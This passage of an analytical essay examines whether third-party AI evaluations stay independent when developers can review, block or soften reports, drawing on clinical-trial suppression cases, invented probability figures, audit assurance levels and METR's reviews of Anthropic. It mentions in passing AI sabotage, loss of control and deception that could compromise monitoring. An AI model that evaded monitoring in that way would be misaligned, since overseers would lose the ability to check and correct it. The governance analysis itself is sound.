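Another weakness of the one-year clause in Olivieri's contract was that the year began when the trial ended, and Apotex could end the trial whenever it liked. An AI contract that starts the waiting period at a model's release gives the developer similar control, because the developer chooses the release date and may never release the model. Starting the period on the day the developer receives the draft is safer.

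Some sponsors could also watch results come in and stop the trial. In the Danish sample from 2012 and 2013, the sponsor could stop 23 of the 42 trials for any reason, and in at least eight it could review the data while the trial was under way. AI developers can often do the same, because the model runs on their computers and they can log the evaluator's tests. A developer that disliked the early results could cut off access and blame a technical problem. The evaluator needs a promise that its tests won't be logged, and the right to publish any results it already has if access ends early.

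AI developers have a defence that drug companies rarely have, because their models change. Boots could not claim to have improved Synthroid since the trial, but an AI developer can truthfully reply that a finding concerns an old version. The finding may still matter, because the new version could have the same fault, but the evaluator can't show this without testing it. A contract could therefore entitle the evaluator to briefly retest the model whenever the developer publicly claims to have fixed a problem.

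The clearest reason not to copy medicine's rules in full is that AI test results can contain hazardous details. Full transcripts from a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might help someone commit a crime, whereas a complete table of a thyroid trial's results hardly could. However, suppressing a result is less effective when the model is public, because outsiders can repeat many AI tests for a few hundred dollars, while repeating Dong's trial would have required new patients and many months.

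AI evaluation has no equivalent of the journal editors either. Evaluators publish on their own websites and developers write their own system cards, so no editor can reject a report because the developer controlled it. Evaluators could apply similar pressure by agreeing to refuse the same terms. The editors' experience suggests that evaluators would also have to check the contracts, since authors often left the restrictions out of their articles or denied having any.

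Finally, Olivieri had an ethics board that could tell her to inform her patients. The people at risk from an AI model may be the entire public, but usually no independent body can direct an evaluator to warn them. The evaluator has to decide for itself, and it may lose its access to the model if it warns the public.

### Trial terms in an AI agreement

| Term or rule in clinical trials | Should an AI agreement adopt it? |
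|---|---|
| The sponsor has no veto over publication | Yes |
| The sponsor has 30 days to comment | Yes, but with a shorter period that starts when the developer receives the draft |
| The sponsor has 60 more days to apply for a patent | Only as a fixed delay to repair a security flaw |
| Authors can see all the data | Yes for the evaluator, including any developer data that its conclusions rely on; readers should not get hazardous transcripts |
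| Investigators register the trial and its main outcome in advance | Yes, with the entry sealed if the model is still secret, and with room for exploratory tests |
| The sponsor must post summary results by a deadline | A contract can set a deadline, but only a law can bind developers that refuse to sign one |
| The sponsor can stop the trial at any time | Only if the evaluator may publish its results so far and say that access ended early |
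| The sponsor writes the first draft or adds its own analysis | No; the developer can publish its analysis under its own name |

An evaluator should also have someone other than the project's leader check each contract for a clause that lets the developer veto publication. Such a reviewer would probably have rejected the veto in Dong's contract. The evaluator should also decide before testing begins who will pay if the developer sues. Olivieri relied at first on a doctors' mutual defence organisation, whose lawyers had to protect her as a client rather than defend the freedom to publish. A small nonprofit could buy insurance or share a legal fund with other evaluators.

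UCSF had a better contract when it later came into conflict with another sponsor. In September 2000 the company Immune Response brought a $7 million legal action against the university after its researchers published negative results from a trial of an experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analysis, and the company had withheld some of the data. This time the university fought back, and the dispute ended only after it filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

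## Judging how much a developer-reviewed report proves

Researchers who suspected drug companies of distorting the record could compare journal articles with the FDA's files. But readers of an AI evaluation usually have only the report, and perhaps a note that the developer reviewed it before publication. How much that review should lower their confidence depends on what the developer could change and what else the evaluator needed from the developer.

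### Six kinds of independence

An evaluation can be only partly independent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that outside assessments may add "robust methodological independence", meaning that outside evaluators choose their own tests. The developer may still decide what these evaluators can see and publish.

| Kind of independence | What to ask | Does prepublication review affect it? |
|---|---|---|
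| Question | Who decided what to investigate? | Only indirectly, if the evaluator avoids questions whose answers it could never publish |
| Method | Who chose the tests and the scoring? | Sometimes, if the developer disputes the scoring as a matter of accuracy |
| Access | Who decided which models, records and staff the evaluator could use? | No, the developer settled this earlier |
| Money | Who pays the evaluator, and could they stop? | No, though an evaluator that fears losing income may give way more easily |
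| Analysis | Who interprets the results? | Yes, if the developer can withhold consent until an interpretation changes |
| Publication | Who can stop or alter the report? | Yes, directly |

The confidentiality that makes developer review necessary can also weaken an evaluation much earlier, by limiting what evaluators can ask. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member describes how METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies. Every question to the companies needed an obvious link to the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be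 unlocked?"

Confidentiality affected the analysis too. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. Once the companies had made their redactions and METR could talk to more people, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. An evaluator may miss something because too few people could discuss the evidence, even if the developer doesn't change the draft.

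### Is a vetted report independent evidence?

The case against relying on a report that the developer had to approve has four premises:

1. A report is independent evidence only if the developer's wishes could not have affected what readers see.
2. A developer with an approval right can block a report, or withhold consent until the evaluator changes it.
3. The developer benefits from favourable reports and is harmed by adverse ones.
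4. Readers can't see what the developer blocked or asked the evaluator to change.

It follows that a favourable report approved by the developer is not independent evidence that the model is safe.

The second premise depends on the contract, and is false if the developer may only comment. The third is usually true, although a developer caught suppressing a finding may suffer more than it would have from the finding itself. On the fourth, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". The argument's weak point is how much people infer from its conclusion. Evidence that isn't fully independent can still be worth something, just as a court may give some weight to testimony from a defendant's friend.

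Evaluators reply that the developer checks the report only for confidential information. Removing the name of an internal tool, for example, doesn't change the evaluator's conclusion, and an evaluator told to change a conclusion can refuse to sign the report. METR said that none of the conclusions in its GPT-5.6 Sol report changed because of OpenAI's review. Sato considered the earlier review of METR's GPT-5 report reasonable for a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

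These assurances are good evidence about the reports that contain them, because METR would have to be lying for them to be false. But an evaluator can give such an assurance only in a published report, so if a developer had blocked another report, there would be no note saying so.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, so any one model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

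| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Total | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| Adverse | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |

If evaluators publish every result honestly, a favourable report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The remaining risk comes from the 40 dangerous models that the test misses.

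Now suppose that developers block half of the adverse reports, whether or not the test was right about the model. All 760 favourable reports still appear, unaltered, so a model with a favourable report still has about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. The 120 missing reports were all adverse, so a reader who knows that an evaluation took place but finds no report should put the chance of danger at about 67 per cent.

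Readers often don't know whether a model was evaluated. Suppose evaluators test only half of the models, chosen at random, and nobody announces which. Of the 560 models without a report, 500 were never tested and 60 had their reports blocked. Among these, 100 of the untested models and 40 of those with blocked reports are dangerous, so the chance that a model without a report is dangerous is 140 in 560, or 25 per cent. Readers started with an estimate of 20 per cent, so they learn little from the missing report.

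Finally, suppose evaluators again test all the models, but developers get half of the adverse reports rewritten as favourable. There are now 880 favourable reports, 120 of them on dangerous models. A model with a favourable report therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, nearly three times what it would be if no reports had been rewritten. Readers have less reason to suspect a problem because no reports are missing.

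| What happens to adverse reports | A favourable report means | No report means |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators publish them all | 5% | Does not occur |
| Developers block half, and readers know which models evaluators tested | 5% | 67% |
| Developers block half, evaluators test only half of the models, and readers can't tell which | 5% | 25% |
| Developers get half rewritten as favourable | 14% | Does not occur |

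Blocking makes the lack of a report misleading but doesn't alter the reports that are published, so the evaluators' reply answers the charge of blocking as far as those reports are concerned. Softening alters the published report itself, so the reply answers that charge only if the evaluator really had the final say over its conclusions. If an evaluator refuses to sign an altered report, the result is a missing report instead of a softened one, which readers can notice if they know about the evaluation.

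A reader who slightly distrusts developers should discount a favourable report only slightly. If the reader sees a one in ten chance that developers soften half of all adverse reports, and otherwise trusts them, a favourable report should leave about a 6 per cent chance that the model has the problem being tested for. After an adverse report, that chance is 67 per cent in every row of the table, because developers have no reason to invent bad news about their own models. Criticism that remains after a developer's review therefore deserves more trust than praise does.

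A report may also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as the evaluator running out of time. If a tenth of favourable reports never appear either, the figure for silence after a known evaluation falls from 67 per cent to about 43.

The quality of the test also matters. If poor access meant that the test caught only half of the dangerous models, a model with an entirely honest favourable report would still have about a 12 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is almost as bad as letting developers rewrite half of the adverse reports.

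### How much could the evaluator have found?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They define an audit as outside experts checking a developer's claims and practices using non-public information.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through an API, some internal information, and company statements taken largely at face value | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
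| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Mainly evidence they gather themselves, including samples of training logs and interviews with staff | Problems in the parts they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
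| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. Apollo Research's four-month assessment inside OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but an assessment's length doesn't show how much the assessors can see.

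Even a correct finding can mislead readers who apply it too broadly. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may examine a company's well-protected public model while a riskier one runs internally, or the company may loosen a filter after the test. A company may also secure its product well but protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without the product's safeguards. At AAL-1, auditors can rule out few of these errors.

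The levels mainly describe how much an auditor can learn, but a reader also needs to know how much the auditor can publish. An auditor with years of unrestricted access could still write a misleading report if the company controlled the wording. The paper covers publication separately. Companies would get set opportunities to correct factual errors, and auditors would record their objections. A company could publish a summary instead of the full report, with the auditor attesting that it is fair.

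### What reports leave out

Readers can apply these distinctions only if reports describe the conditions of the work. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) designed a template for such descriptions after reviewing 25 earlier works and interviewing experts. An audit card covers six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed and communicated the findings. Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

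Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some written by developers and some by outsiders. Each feature got 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for access and resources. Integrity, which includes conflicts of interest and contract terms, averaged 0.15. Only three reports included any information on integrity, mostly about the people who provided human scores for comparison. None of the 20 explained what would make its findings out of date.

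The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed it and justified this. The sample is small and ends before OpenAI published its contract excerpts in November 2025. METR's notes on independence now give much more of this information. Still, the two features with the lowest scores are the ones readers most need to judge independence, and regulators had done little to demand them. Of the 21 governance frameworks the researchers examined, eight called for reporting on integrity and two on access.

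The card covers nondisclosure agreements, redactions and the reviewers' relationship to the developer, but has no direct question about whether the developer could have stopped publication. An evaluator that uses the card should add one.

### Can voluntary evaluation be called oversight?

METR says in its notes on independence that its work is not formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

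Voluntary checks can change how companies behave. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, to certify their products because customers avoid products without a trusted certificate. Brundage and colleagues also point out that voluntary tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems, and that developers fixed these problems before release. Early customs about access and disclosure may later shape what the law requires.

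Developers can decline a voluntary evaluation, and those that decline may be the ones that most need it. Customers can't put much pressure on a company that sells little or nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. The word "audit" can also mislead people. The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. If people made the same mistake about AI, a few weeks of testing could reassure them about an entire company.

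Brundage and colleagues also think goodwill isn't enough. They want governments to back a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. They also want auditors to treat a company's refusal to give access as evidence against it, unless the company adequately justifies the refusal. The calculation supports that rule, provided people outside the company learn of the refusal.

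Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, co-founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, as only an early "bronze standard". He also discloses AVERI's donors, who include an AI insurance company and several current and former employees of leading AI companies. Readers should take those interests into account, as they would an evaluator's.

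Much of the dispute comes from confusing evidence with oversight. A report is good evidence if the evaluator was able to find problems and free to describe them. Oversight also requires that the developer can't refuse to be evaluated and that a bad result has consequences. A reader can therefore believe METR's findings about a model without believing that anyone oversees its developer.

### A reader's checklist

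1. **What exactly does the report conclude, and about which model?** A finding about one version may not hold for the next, or for the company as a whole.
2. **Who chose the questions and the method?** METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out what METR thinks the public needs to know about AI development inside companies, so readers can look for questions that a particular report didn't answer.
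3. **What could the evaluator see, and for how long?** The assurance levels give a rough scale.
4. **Which facts come only from the developer?** If the conclusion depends on them, it is only as reliable as the developer's word.
5. **What does the evaluator stand to lose?** Free access to models counts as well as money.
6. **What could the developer do to the report, and what did it do?** The power matters even if the developer didn't use it.
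7. **Can outsiders check the evidence that decided the conclusion?** If not, the reader is relying on the evaluator's judgement.
8. **Would anyone have known about a blocked report?** If so, the developer had less to gain from blocking it.

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research is a good test of the list. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

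Anthropic set the subject by writing the report under review, but METR chose which of the report's claims to assess and how to rate them. METR did not closely examine Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before research on weapons or hacking, because it lacked the expertise. From 6 March to 27 April, METR worked with an unpublished supplement, the questions from Anthropic's staff survey, and private answers. The review comes closest to AAL-1.

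Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which was the main evidence it relied on, shows why the fourth question is useful. The lowest chance employees could give Opus 4.6 of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, they could each have thought the chance was 49 per cent. Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw only summaries of those exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

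METR takes no payment for this work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, although it would lose access to Anthropic's unreleased models if it annoyed the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if nothing had appeared.

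The private material made METR less worried, but METR still needed outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. That evidence was its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Outsiders can examine both, so the favourable conclusion doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. METR's criticism deserves even more trust, because Anthropic allowed its publication despite having the power to block it.

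As with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published two versions and recommends the original. The updated version omits one significant and one minor criticism that METR expected Anthropic to resolve by revising its report. Neither version applies to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.
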